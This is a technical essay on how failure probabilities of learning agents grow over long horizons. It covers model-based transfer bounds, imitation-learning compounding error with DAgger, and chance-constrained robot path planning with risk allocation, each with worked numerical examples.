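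### From the model's failure probability to the real one

The side-by-side argument also works for failures, and there it needs no discounting. If the agent fails in the world but not in the model, the two runs must have parted at some point. So for any policy,

Pr(failure within T steps in the world) ≤ Pr(failure within T steps in the model) + 1 − (1−ε_T/2)^T.

The last term is at most Tε_T/2, by a union bound over the steps at which the runs can diverge. It has only one factor of the horizon because a wrong transition can change a failure probability by at most 1, whereas it can change a value by as much as the whole effective horizon. It has no power of γ because the assumption limits the error at every step, as in the round-by-round version of Nayebi's bound.

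Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this kind of bound for every event that depends on a fixed number of steps. They also show that the worst case can occur, using one system that never fails and another that fails with the same small probability at every step. If the agent's model is the first system and its real environment is the second, the actual probability of failure grows with T.

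The bound may still be far too high in a given case. Bian and Abate test it on an artificial weather model in which rain depends on humidity. They divide humidity into 1,000 intervals and calculate a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within three days. The exact answer is 0.365845, so the error is about 0.0004. They state that the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.003, but their own rule for choosing the number of intervals supports only 0.006. Even over three steps, the bound is at least seven times the actual error, because errors in different places partly cancel or don't affect the event.

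The classical lemma covers policies that depend only on the current state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that depend on the whole history, such as those of an agent with memory.

### Where the control error enters

The failure probability in the model includes the control error. Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse in runs of 200 steps, with ε_T = 0.0002. The best policy would collide in 0.4% of simulated runs, and the planner finds one that collides in 1%, so the control error is 0.6 percentage points. The model error adds 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 1.98%, to the 1%, so the real probability of a collision is at most 2.98%.

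A perfect planner would lower the bound to 2.38%, but halving the model's error would lower it further, to about 2%. Over 1,000 steps, the model's current error alone contributes 9.5%, so no planner could bring the bound within a 5% failure budget.

Comparing the robot's policy with the best possible policy in the real world counts the model error twice, because the best real policy may look worse in the model than it is and the chosen policy may look better. Lobel and Parr split the loss into these two errors and the difference between the policies inside the model, which is zero or less for a perfect planner. In the example, the chosen policy could be up to 4.6 percentage points worse than the best real one. *CyberWorld* (2026), which trains agents to defend computer networks, uses the same split with the classical bound and its squared effective horizon. A safety guarantee only needs to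 bound how often the chosen policy fails, so it counts the model error once.

### Runs that end

These bounds use a fixed maximum horizon, although many tasks finish much sooner. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) note that the bound for a fixed number of steps "rapidly converges to 1" and present an alternative that uses the expected length instead of the maximum. If N is the number of steps until the agent either fails or reaches a state from which it can no longer fail, the failure probabilities in the world and the model differ by at most ε_T/2 times the expected value of N. With ε_T = 0.0002 and an average of 50 steps, the difference is at most 0.5 percentage points, even if a few runs last for thousands of steps.

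The bound holds only if the model is right about which states can no longer lead to failure. Spork and colleagues give an example where this condition is not met, and three states with almost the same transition probabilities have chances of 0, one half and 1 of eventually reaching the target. A model learned from data may easily miss a very rare route to failure and treat a state as permanently safe. If an agent never finishes its work, the expected length is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

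A similar lemma exists for the expected cost of reaching a goal without discounting. According to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026), it applies only if the model meets an extra accuracy condition that depends on the policy's expected cost. The permitted error also grows as the smallest cost of a step approaches zero.

### Calculating the effect of controller faults

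So far, the model error has been added at the end. The MOSAIC verifier instead includes controller faults in the model. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced it to check neural networks that control physical systems. Bacci and Parker assume that the physics is deterministic and known exactly. The uncertainty comes from a fault model, which lists what may happen when the network chooses an action. For example, the action might fail to execute, or execute twice.

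A physical system has infinitely many possible starting positions, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes, each given by a range for every variable such as angle and speed. It then works forward from the starting boxes:

1. It splits each box until the network chooses the same action throughout each part, up to a set precision.
2. It calculates a new box that contains every state the action could lead to, once for each possible fault.
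3. It stops at the horizon or when a box touches a failure state.
4. It computes the highest probability of failure from each starting box.

The new boxes may contain states that the real system can't reach, so the result can be too high but never too low. MOSAIC can refine the result by splitting the starting boxes that look unsafe and repeating the calculation.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. Over a horizon of seven steps, each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice. A union bound that counts every such fault as a failure gives 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is vacuous, and the exact probability of at least one fault is 79%. MOSAIC instead checks whether faults lead to failure. For part of the pendulum's starting region, it proves that the failure probability is zero, because a doubled action there can't bring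 the pendulum into a failure state within seven steps.

The calculation quickly comes to require a lot of computing time. For seven steps, the pendulum analysis used about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 refinements, and the run took roughly 50 minutes on a four-core computer. The networks had trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. For a task of that length, someone would have to repeat the check during operation or add up the bounds for about 143 consecutive seven-step stretches. Adding them up would also require a bound that covers every state in which a stretch might begin.

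MOSAIC's guarantee also leaves out errors in the modelled physics, and the L1 distance is a poor way to account for them. If the cart moves to 1.000 metres and the model predicts 1.001, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Their L1 distance is therefore 2, the largest possible, and the transfer bound is vacuous after one step.

### Small errors that stay small

For continuous systems it makes more sense to measure how far apart the two predicted states are. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for systems without randomness. It assumes that the environment, the reward and the policy are all smooth, meaning that a small change in their input causes a proportionally small change in their output. Let K be the most by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states, including the policy's reaction to that difference. With correct rewards,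 the error in the value is then at most proportional to

1/((1−γ)(1−γK)).

At γ = 0.99 and K = 0.9, the second factor is only about 9. At K = 1 it is 100, and the bound again includes the square of the effective horizon. Once K exceeds about 1.01 there is no bound, because a small error may grow faster than the discount shrinks it.

The condition is hard to meet. In this lemma, K equals L(1+M), where L is the sensitivity of the environment and M is that of the policy, so a more responsive policy always makes the bound worse. In practice, a controller that reacts strongly to deviations may keep small errors from growing. The result also concerns smooth rewards. A collision happens at a sharp boundary, where a millimetre can separate success from failure, so a safety guarantee would need a margin around that boundary.

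### Accuracy where the policy goes

The other approach allows the model's accuracy to vary between states. The simulation lemma, which Jamieson presents in a 2026 reinforcement learning course at the University of Washington, rests on an exact formula that writes the difference between the policy's real and simulated values as a sum over states. Each state's contribution depends on how often the policy visits it in the model, how wrong the predictions are there, and how much those errors affect later reward, so a state the policy never visits in the model contributes nothing. Similarly, the real and simulated probabilities of failure differ by at most the expected sum of the total variation distances along the run. The classical bound replaces every term of that sum with the worst one.

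Average errors are easier to measure than worst-case errors because they can be estimated from data, but they hold only for the situations in the data. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the bound that uses the average error and adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both terms still contain the squared effective horizon, which is why some researchers let their agents plan for fewer than ten steps in a learned model. In another version, training matches the distribution of whole transitions, including which states occur, and the effective horizon is no longer squared in the model-error term. Luo and colleagues conclude that this solves compounding errors. That seems too generous, because their new error measure already includes the accumulated drift between the states visited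 in the model and in the world. They acknowledge that reaching the same numerical error takes more data.

A planner makes the problem worse because its search for high scores tends to lead it to places where the model is too optimistic. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use this tendency to improve the model. They reward a separate agent for reaching states where the model predicts badly, collect real data there, and retrain the model. They prove that the error in any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest total reward such an agent can earn. The constant depends on how smoothly values vary between neighbouring states.

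One of their guarantees appears to contain the effective horizon only once:

γκε_T/(2(1−γ)),

where rewards are at most 1, ε_T is now the average L1 distance over the training data, and the network that detects errors is perfect. The coverage constant κ has to be large enough that no policy's discounted number of visits to any state and action exceeds κ times its share of the data. But the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), while the shares add up to 1. So κ is at least 1/(1−γ), and the second factor is hidden inside it. With the best possible coverage, the formula is exactly the classical bound with the worst-case error replaced by an average. That can still be a great improvement if the model is bad only in places that no relevant policy visits.

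The experiments support the method, though they measure prediction errors and rewards, not failure probabilities. Dann and colleagues tested five simulated control tasks in which the initial data contained few examples of difficult events, such as a foot hitting the ground. Their method reduced prediction error in those difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so choosing a model by average error would have selected the wrong one. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained entirely in the improved simulators came close to the best possible real performance, while three of the four trained in ordinary simulators failed to achieve meaningful performance. If ε_T also fell by a factor of two, the same failure budget would cover about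 twice as many steps.

All of this depends on coverage. Dann and colleagues say the guarantee is void if the data miss the states that an exploiting policy would visit. Kearns and Singh's original algorithm handles this more cautiously. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and in the algorithm's model, every transition out of the known states leads to a single dead end without reward. A policy's score in this model therefore cannot exceed what it would achieve in the world, apart from small errors within the known region. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) has a similar condition, and its guarantee applies as long as the agent reaches nothing unknown within the effective horizon.

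For safety, we can count the dead end as a failure. The model then has to be accurate only in known states, and the chance of leaving them becomes part of the failure probability in the model. If the warehouse robot has a 0.5% chance of entering unfamiliar territory during a simulated run, its bound rises from 2.98% to 3.48%. Longer runs require a more accurate model of the known states, which takes more data. In Kearns and Singh's analysis, the number of visits needed to each state grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. A run ten times as long needs a tenth of the error per step to keep the same total error, which requires about a hundred times as many observations of each state.

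## An agent that copies an expert

Many agents learn by copying an expert instead of learning a score or a model of the world. Engineers record the expert doing the task, such as a person driving a car, and train a policy to choose the same actions. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded step as a separate training example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. The expert's actions are now the standard of good behaviour, so the control error is the rate at which the learner picks a different action. One mistake can lead to more, because a wrong action may take the learner to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy.

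*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a typical case in which a simple predictor learned to steer a car in a video game from screenshots. It matched the human driver's steering well, even on recordings held back from training, but the car fell off the track three or four times per lap. No amount of extra recordings fixed this. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road. The screen then looks different from most of the training images, so the next error is more likely and usually larger.

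### Leaving the expert's path and staying lost

Suppose each run lasts T steps, every step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound as T²ε and notes that some problems reach it.

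An example with three states shows where the two factors of T come from. From the starting state, turning left leads to a good state, where every step has cost 0, and turning right leads to a bad state, where every step has cost 1. The expert always turns left. The learner turns right with probability 10% but copies the expert perfectly in the good state. In a run of T = 100 steps, only the first is taken from the starting state, so the learner's error rate on the expert's runs is ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001. Training never covered the bad state, and the learner happens to choose an action that keeps it there. If the wrong turn also has cost 1, a run that goes wrong has a total cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is Tε × T = T²ε.

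The first factor of T comes from the union bound. The learner disagrees with the expert at an average of Tε steps in an expert run, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε, or 10% here. The second factor comes from the learner failing to recover after a disagreement, which can add a loss as high as 1 for each of the T steps.

A safety guarantee may need only the first factor. The side-by-side argument from the previous section also works with the expert's policy in place of the learned model, and it gives

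Pr(learner fails within T steps) ≤ Pr(expert fails within T steps) + Tε.

The quadratic bound matters when harm accumulates. An agent that publishes one private record per step after a mistake does far more damage if it takes a thousand steps to recover than if it takes two.

Ross and colleagues also quote an exact count by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. With an error rate of ε when the previous output is correct, the expected number of mistakes is

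T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula fits a sequence with two possible outputs, where each new error reverses all later outputs until another error reverses them back. For ε = 0.001, the program makes 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps, although Tε is only 0.1. Over 1,000 steps it makes 284. After that, about half of its outputs are wrong, so the count stops growing quadratically and grows roughly in proportion to the length.

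Discounting replaces T with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm*, a university lecture, gives the three-state example with discounting and a reward of 1 per step in the good state. The learner loses εγ/(1−γ)², which is 9.9 of the expert's 99 points at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. The lecture's general bound is 2ε/(1−γ)², so the effective horizon is squared, as in the simulation lemma. Here ε is a discounted average, so late mistakes add little to it, much as they barely affect Nayebi's discounted score. At γ = 0.99, a learner that copies the expert perfectly for 1,000 steps and then always makes a mistake has an ε of only about one in 23,000.

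### Corrections on the learner's own states

More recordings of good driving don't show the learner how to get back to the middle of the road. Ross and Bagnell proposed training it on the states it reaches when it drives. In one version, the forward training algorithm, engineers train a separate policy for each step. The policies for the earlier steps drive, then the expert takes over, and engineers train the next policy on what the expert does. This works for short tasks, but a task with a thousand steps requires a thousand policies.

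DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy instead:

1. The expert does the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy controls the agent. In each state it reaches, the expert indicates the right action, which goes into the data even though the agent doesn't carry it out.
3. Engineers train a new policy on all the data collected so far.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, and finally keep the policy that does best on fresh runs.

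Bagnell reports that, in the driving game, DAgger quickly came close to zero falls per lap using the same number of teacher examples as ordinary cloning.

The accompanying guarantee depends on μ, the largest increase in total cost that can result if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over (Ross and colleagues write u). If ε is now the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most μTε.

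The proof uses a series of drivers. Driver k lets the learner steer for the first k steps and the expert steer for the rest, so driver 0 is the expert and driver T is the learner. Two neighbouring drivers differ only in who steers at one step, so their expected costs differ by at most μ times the chance that the learner errs at that step. Over all T steps, these differences add up to at most μTε. Each difference excludes the learner's later mistakes, because the expert steers for the rest of the run in both cases.

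If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, μ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. If mistakes are irreversible, μ can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. In the three-state example, the mistake is irreversible if nothing leads out of the bad state. If there is an exit, DAgger can teach the learner to use it.

The same proof bounds the probability of a failure. Let μ now be the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of failing later in the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This μ is at most 1, and the learner's failure probability exceeds the expert's by at most μTε. With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, a plain union bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If a competent driver who takes over after a wrong turn crashes in at most 2% of cases, the bound is 0.02. The ability to recover from errors can therefore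 extend a guarantee to fifty times as many steps without making the learner more accurate.

The theorem requires this value of μ in every state the learner can reach, which is hard to satisfy. If the car has even a tiny chance of ending up at a cliff edge, where one wrong movement is fatal, μ is close to 1. A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which only adds up the average damage of the learner's mistakes. A learner that is very reliable near cliffs and careless on open roads could have a good bound. But estimating the average damage means judging which mistakes the expert could have recovered from, and for dangerous states this probably requires a simulator.

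DAgger's guarantee also includes an added constant. After about μT rounds of training, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies it has produced has an extra cost of at most μTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states visited in training. The constant matters little when the total cost is in the hundreds, but it makes a bound on a failure probability useless unless it is well below 1. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so a safety guarantee would need many more rounds. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds the proof requires rises to order μ²T², although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this, and the driving game needed far fewer.

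Every round also lets an imperfect policy control the agent. Falling off a track in a video game does no harm, but a robot working near people could cause the harm that training is meant to prevent. DAgger allows the expert to take control at randomly chosen steps, most often in the early rounds, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whole demonstrations as evidence

The three-state example takes the learner's error rate as given. With real recordings, one demonstration is enough to show that the expert turns left, and a learner that copies it exactly never reaches the bad state. The quadratic bound gives the most damage a given error rate can do, not how much damage remains after training on a certain number of demonstrations.

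Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a longer run may do no harm if training minimises the log loss (recounted in Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*). The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Its sum over a demonstration measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it means choosing the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable.

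The argument is short for experts and learners that never act at random. For a given policy, let p be the probability that an expert run contains at least one step where the policy would act differently. Suppose training picks from a fixed collection of |Π| policies, one of which is identical to the expert. Minimising the log loss then selects a policy that agrees with every recorded action, because any disagreement has an infinite loss. A policy whose p is above some value x agrees with n independent demonstrations with probability at most (1−x)^n, which is below e^(−xn). By a union bound over the collection, the chance that any such policy passes is at most |Π|e^(−xn). With 95% confidence, the selected policy therefore has

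p ≤ ln(20|Π|)/n.

The bound does not depend on the horizon because it is a union bound over candidate policies instead of steps, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, p is at most 1.7%, so the learner's failure probability can exceed the expert's by at most 1.7 percentage points, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. But each demonstration has to be as long as a run, so longer runs still require more work from the expert. A thousand demonstrations of 100,000 steps contain a thousand times as many expert decisions as the same number of 100-step demonstrations.

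Looking at whole demonstrations also avoids counting the same departure many times. For the earlier agent that misreads its instructions in one run in 1,000, p is 0.001, while over a run of 1,000 steps Tε is 1.

The horizon T disappears from the bound only if the total reward of a run is bounded independently of T and the same policy, with the same parameters, acts at every step. If the total reward is at most 1, a departure from the expert loses at most 1, but if each step can earn up to 1, it may lose T. If a separate policy is trained for each step, with |Π₁| candidates per step, there are |Π₁|^T combinations, whose logarithm is T ln|Π₁|. The table shows the resulting shortfall in reward, leaving out constants and the confidence level.

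| | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | ln\|Π\|/n | T ln\|Π\|/n |
| A separate policy for each step | T ln\|Π₁\|/n | T² ln\|Π₁\|/n |

The quadratic growth returns only in the last cell. The first cell is the relevant one for many safety guarantees, because most modern agents use one neural network throughout a run and the probability of a failure is at most 1 however long the run lasts.

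Experiments on two standard tasks are consistent with this. For the simulated walking robot Walker2d, the cloned policy's shortfall did not depend on the length of the run, and in the Atari game Beamrider it shrank slightly as runs grew longer. Text generation also fits the theory, since a language model chooses each piece of text from a finite list. But if writing longer texts correctly takes a more complicated policy, ln|Π| increases with T, and so does the bound.

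The guarantee is weaker for an expert whose actions are partly random, such as a person writing text, who won't always choose the same next word. In general, the total variation distance between the learner's runs and the expert's then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. In the example with a million candidates, reducing this distance to 1% can take hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, compared with about 1,700 for an expert that never acts at random.

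### An expert the learner cannot match

The argument also assumes that one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* criticises this assumption for language models trained on worked answers. The guarantee is useful only if the set of candidate policies is small and includes the policy of the person who wrote the answers, which requires strong assumptions about that person's behaviour.

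A robot may be unable to copy a person because it perceives less. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees, nearly as well as the pilot did. Its controller had no memory and a narrow field of view, so the drone would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and then fly sideways into it while avoiding the next. A pilot who remembers the first tree acts on information that the controller doesn't have, so training cannot make the two agree everywhere.

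The horizon matters again in such cases. If the best available policy must disagree with the expert on 0.1% of steps, independently, it departs from the expert at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps, however many demonstrations it learns from. Some of these disagreements may be harmless and others fatal, but demonstrations alone don't show which. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) concludes that the learner has to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes are costly. It looks for methods that need as little interaction as possible, because interaction takes computing power and may be unsafe.

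Engineers can avoid the assumption about candidates by testing the finished policy on demonstrations held out from training. If the policy agrees with every action in 300 of these demonstrations, p is below 1% with 95% confidence, whether or not the expert belongs to the collection. This test works for any horizon that the demonstrations cover, but it is strict because it counts a harmless disagreement the same as a fatal one.

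### Actions on a continuous scale

Checking whether the learner's action equals the expert's doesn't work for continuous actions such as turning a steering wheel. A learned angle will practically never match the expert's exactly, so the learner departs at the first step of every run and p is 1. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantees rely on measures such as total variation distance, in which a learner can't get close to a deterministic expert when actions are continuous. The obvious alternative is to measure how far apart the two actions are, but then we must also show that small differences in the actions have small consequences.

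Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can fail badly even in systems that seem safe. They study smooth, deterministic systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control. The learner sees recordings of the expert but doesn't know how the system responds to actions. For some families of such problems, every learner that produces a smooth, deterministic policy has an error in operation that is exponentially larger in T than the best achievable error on the expert's states. The result still holds if the policy adds random noise that doesn't depend on the state, and it applies to every training method that uses only the expert's data, including reinforcement learning from recordings.

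The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the systems unstable, and small deviations then grow at every step.

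With such growth, extra accuracy lengthens a safe run only slightly. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, and a robot collides once it is a metre off course. This takes 73 steps if the deviation starts at one millimetre, and only 24 more if it starts at a tenth of a millimetre. If errors added up linearly, cutting the error to a tenth would allow a run ten times as long. Better training therefore cannot make such a policy safe for long runs, and designers have to change the policy or the data.

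In a simulation of one such system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further from the expert's path. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses four or eight actions at a time and carries them all out, improved it further. The agent doesn't react to its own deviations during a chunk, so the system's natural stability can reduce them. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than all the learned policies.

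The theorem does not cover these more complex policies because they are not smooth, depend on more than the current state, or use randomness that varies with the state. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that smooth policies with more general randomness still have either exponential error or an error that falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's states. Chunking also creates a safety risk, since a robot that commits to eight actions cannot respond if somebody steps in front of it after the second. And if the system is unstable without control, error grows exponentially for some problems, whatever the policy or training method.

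Rounding the actions to a finite list would make exact agreement possible again, but the learner would be copying a slightly inaccurate version of the expert. Rounding errors of one millimetre per step never add up to more than ten millimetres if every step reduces earlier deviations by 10%, but if every step increases them by 10%, the rounding alone eventually takes the robot off course.

The lower bound is a worst case, and Walker2d, whose joints take continuous commands, showed no growth with the horizon. The theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds. A learner that does know can in principle avoid the exponential growth, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. A better model of the world can therefore limit a control error that would persist even with more demonstrations of the same kind.

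More varied demonstrations can help too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert's policy is smooth and keeps the system stable. The recordings then show how the expert corrects the small deviations that the learner will produce. According to Bagnell, Dean Pomerleau used synthetic training data for much the same purpose in his work on a self-driving vehicle, published in 1989.

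## A robot planner with a fixed collision budget

Planners for robots and vehicles often start from a failure budget δ and look for the best path on which the probability of any collision stays below δ. In the earlier cases, the failure probability was instead a result, obtained after the agent had learned a model or a policy. The planner's limit is a chance constraint, meaning a limit on the probability of violating a condition. A chance constraint is joint if it covers the whole path and individual if it covers one time step.

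Operators usually want a joint constraint. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) give the example of an underwater vehicle whose owners care about the chance of losing it over a whole mission, not at each instant. Ono and Williams prefer a budget to a penalty in the score because it is hard to say how many scientific discoveries a lost vehicle is worth.

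These planners assume zero model error, meaning that the vehicle's response to its controls and the size of the disturbances are known. The remaining risk comes from wind, currents and imprecise position measurements. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams) represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution, whereas earlier work assumed fixed limits on it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, no path is perfectly safe, so the planner has to accept some risk.

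### Dividing the budget

Calculating the exact probability of a collision over T steps requires an integral over the vehicle's positions at all T steps together, which takes too long for a planner that compares many paths. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, lets the planner check a simpler condition at each step instead. If the collision probability at each step t is at most δₜ, and the δₜ add up to at most the budget δ, then the probability of a collision anywhere on the path is also at most δ.

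The planner then converts each δₜ into a safety margin. With normally distributed errors, a vehicle that plans to pass 1.64 standard deviations from a flat wall has a 5% chance of being on the wrong side of it. Splitting a 5% budget equally over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations. For 1,000 steps, the margin is 3.89. The margin grows much more slowly than the per-step risk shrinks because the tail of the normal distribution falls off so quickly.

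An equal split still wastes part of the budget. Ono and Williams compare the planner to a racing driver who may crash with a probability of at most 0.1%. A good driver keeps well away from the wall on the straights and cuts close to it at the corners, where this saves time. Ono and Williams call this risk allocation. For the 20-step path, suppose that only two steps pass over an underwater peak. The planner could give those two steps 2.05% each and the other 18 steps 0.05% each, which still adds up to 5%. The margin would shrink from 2.81 to 2.04 standard deviations over the peak and grow to 3.29 elsewhere, where there is plenty of room.

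Their algorithm finds such a division by trial:

1. It gives every step an equal share, δ/T.
2. It converts the shares into margins and plans the best path that respects them.
3. Where the path doesn't touch its margin, it lowers the share towards the risk the vehicle actually runs there.
4. It divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the path does touch the margin, and plans again.

No round can make the plan worse, because the algorithm only takes away risk that the path wasn't using. But it may not find the best possible division of the risk.

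The sum that the planner limits is the expected number of steps in collision, as in the proof of the union bound. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) limit this expected number directly, which lets them use dynamic programming, a standard method that plans backwards from the last step. They apply it to simulated landings on Mars and the Moon.

### An underwater vehicle above the seabed

Ono and Williams tested risk allocation on a vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle should fly as low as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom over 20 five-second steps. They compared three planners and simulated each plan 100,000 times to measure how often it failed.

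| Planner | Measured collision rate | Average altitude (metres) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 |

Ellipsoidal relaxation, an older method, also spreads the risk evenly over the steps. Its collision rate is so low that most of the difference in altitude probably comes from its very loose bound rather than the even split. A plot of the new algorithm's progress from an equal split gives a fairer comparison. The values in it lie between 82 and 88, so moving risk between steps improved the result by at most about 7% in that case.

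Particle control chooses a path by checking it against a small number of simulated disturbances, here 20. The vehicle flew lowest with this method but exceeded its collision budget, because 20 samples are too few to estimate a 5% risk.

With risk allocation, the measured collision rate was 3.7%, which is 1.3 percentage points below the 5% budget. If the plan used its whole budget, the expected number of steps below the seabed was 0.05 per run, so a failing run spent an average of 0.05/0.037, or about 1.35, steps there. Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* reports a similar gap in a second experiment, with an average failure rate of 3.78% for a 5% budget over 237 random problems of ten steps each.

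Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, argue that such gaps between the budget and the actual failure rate are usually small, because a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. They say that with independent steps, a 1% budget would produce a failure rate of about 0.99%. This is plausible when the steps are several seconds apart and a current can move the vehicle a long way in between, but the argument fails when the steps are close together.

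### More time steps on the same path

Suppose a vehicle passing close to an obstacle has a 0.2% chance of overlapping it at any sampled instant. Adding up these probabilities gives 2% for ten samples and 200% for a thousand, but the physical risk hardly changes. A vehicle that is half a metre off course now will still be about half a metre off a millisecond later, so almost all the overlaps occur in the same few runs. A planner with a budget of 1% would accept this pass with five samples and reject it with six.

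Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, prove that when the errors are normally distributed, the sum of the collision probabilities at the sampled points tends to infinity on every path as the number of points grows. Such errors can carry the vehicle anywhere, so each path has some ε > 0 such that the collision probability is at least ε at every point. The sum over k points is therefore at least kε. Treating the points as independent doesn't help, because the estimate is then at least 1−(1−ε)^k, which tends to 1. Neither limit depends on the true collision probability, so with enough samples the planner would reject every path, whatever the budget.

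The error is already large at ordinary sampling rates. In one test case, a robot moved through a two-dimensional space with obstacles along a path with about a hundred sampled points. The true collision probability was 1.01%, but adding the probabilities at each point gave 22.67%, and the formula for independent steps gave 20.35%. The two formulas nearly agree, so the dependence between steps must account for nearly all of the error. If the individual probabilities are roughly right, a run that collides does so at about 22 of the sampled points on average.

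Sampling more coarsely is unsafe because the vehicle can cut a corner between two samples. In *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2022) measured both errors on 100 random paths with an average collision probability of 0.27. The table gives the average sum at each sampling rate and the share of paths on which the sum was at least as high as the true risk, to within 0.1%.

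| Sampling rate | Average sum | Paths where the sum was high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 82% |
| 55 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.25 | 100% |

At a rate of 10, the sum is almost exactly right on average, but it underestimates the risk on 41% of the paths. At the rates where the sum never underestimates the risk, its average is above 1, which is uninformative because any probability is at most 1.

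The practical effect is smaller than these figures suggest, because the margin grows slowly with the number of samples. For a budget of 1%, going from ten samples to a thousand widens it from 3.09 to 4.26 standard deviations. Janson and colleagues point out that moving a path only slightly further from the obstacles can often make it much safer. The wider margin matters most in tight spaces, where it may close a gap and leave the planner with a long detour or no path.

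### Simulating whole paths

Janson and colleagues avoid the sum by simulating complete runs. Each simulation includes random disturbances, sensor noise and the controller's course corrections. The estimated collision probability is the share of runs that collide. A run that overlaps an obstacle at 22 sampled points counts once, so checking for collisions more often makes the estimate more accurate without inflating it.

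This takes many runs if collisions are rare. At a true risk of 1%, plain counting needs about 10,000 runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of that risk. Janson and colleagues use two techniques to reduce the number:

- **Importance sampling:** They shift the simulated disturbances towards the obstacles, so that many more runs collide. Each run then gets a weight that corrects for how much more often it occurs in the simulation than in reality.
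- **Control variates:** They also count how often each run crosses simplified versions of the obstacles' edges. The expected count is a sum over time steps like the one in Boole's inequality, and is quick to calculate. If the simulated runs contain more crossings than expected, they probably contain too many collisions as well, and the planner corrects its estimate downwards. The correlation between crossings and collisions was about 0.8, which on its own reduces the variance by almost two thirds.

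The sum is therefore still useful as a rough indicator of risk, even where it is far too high as a bound.

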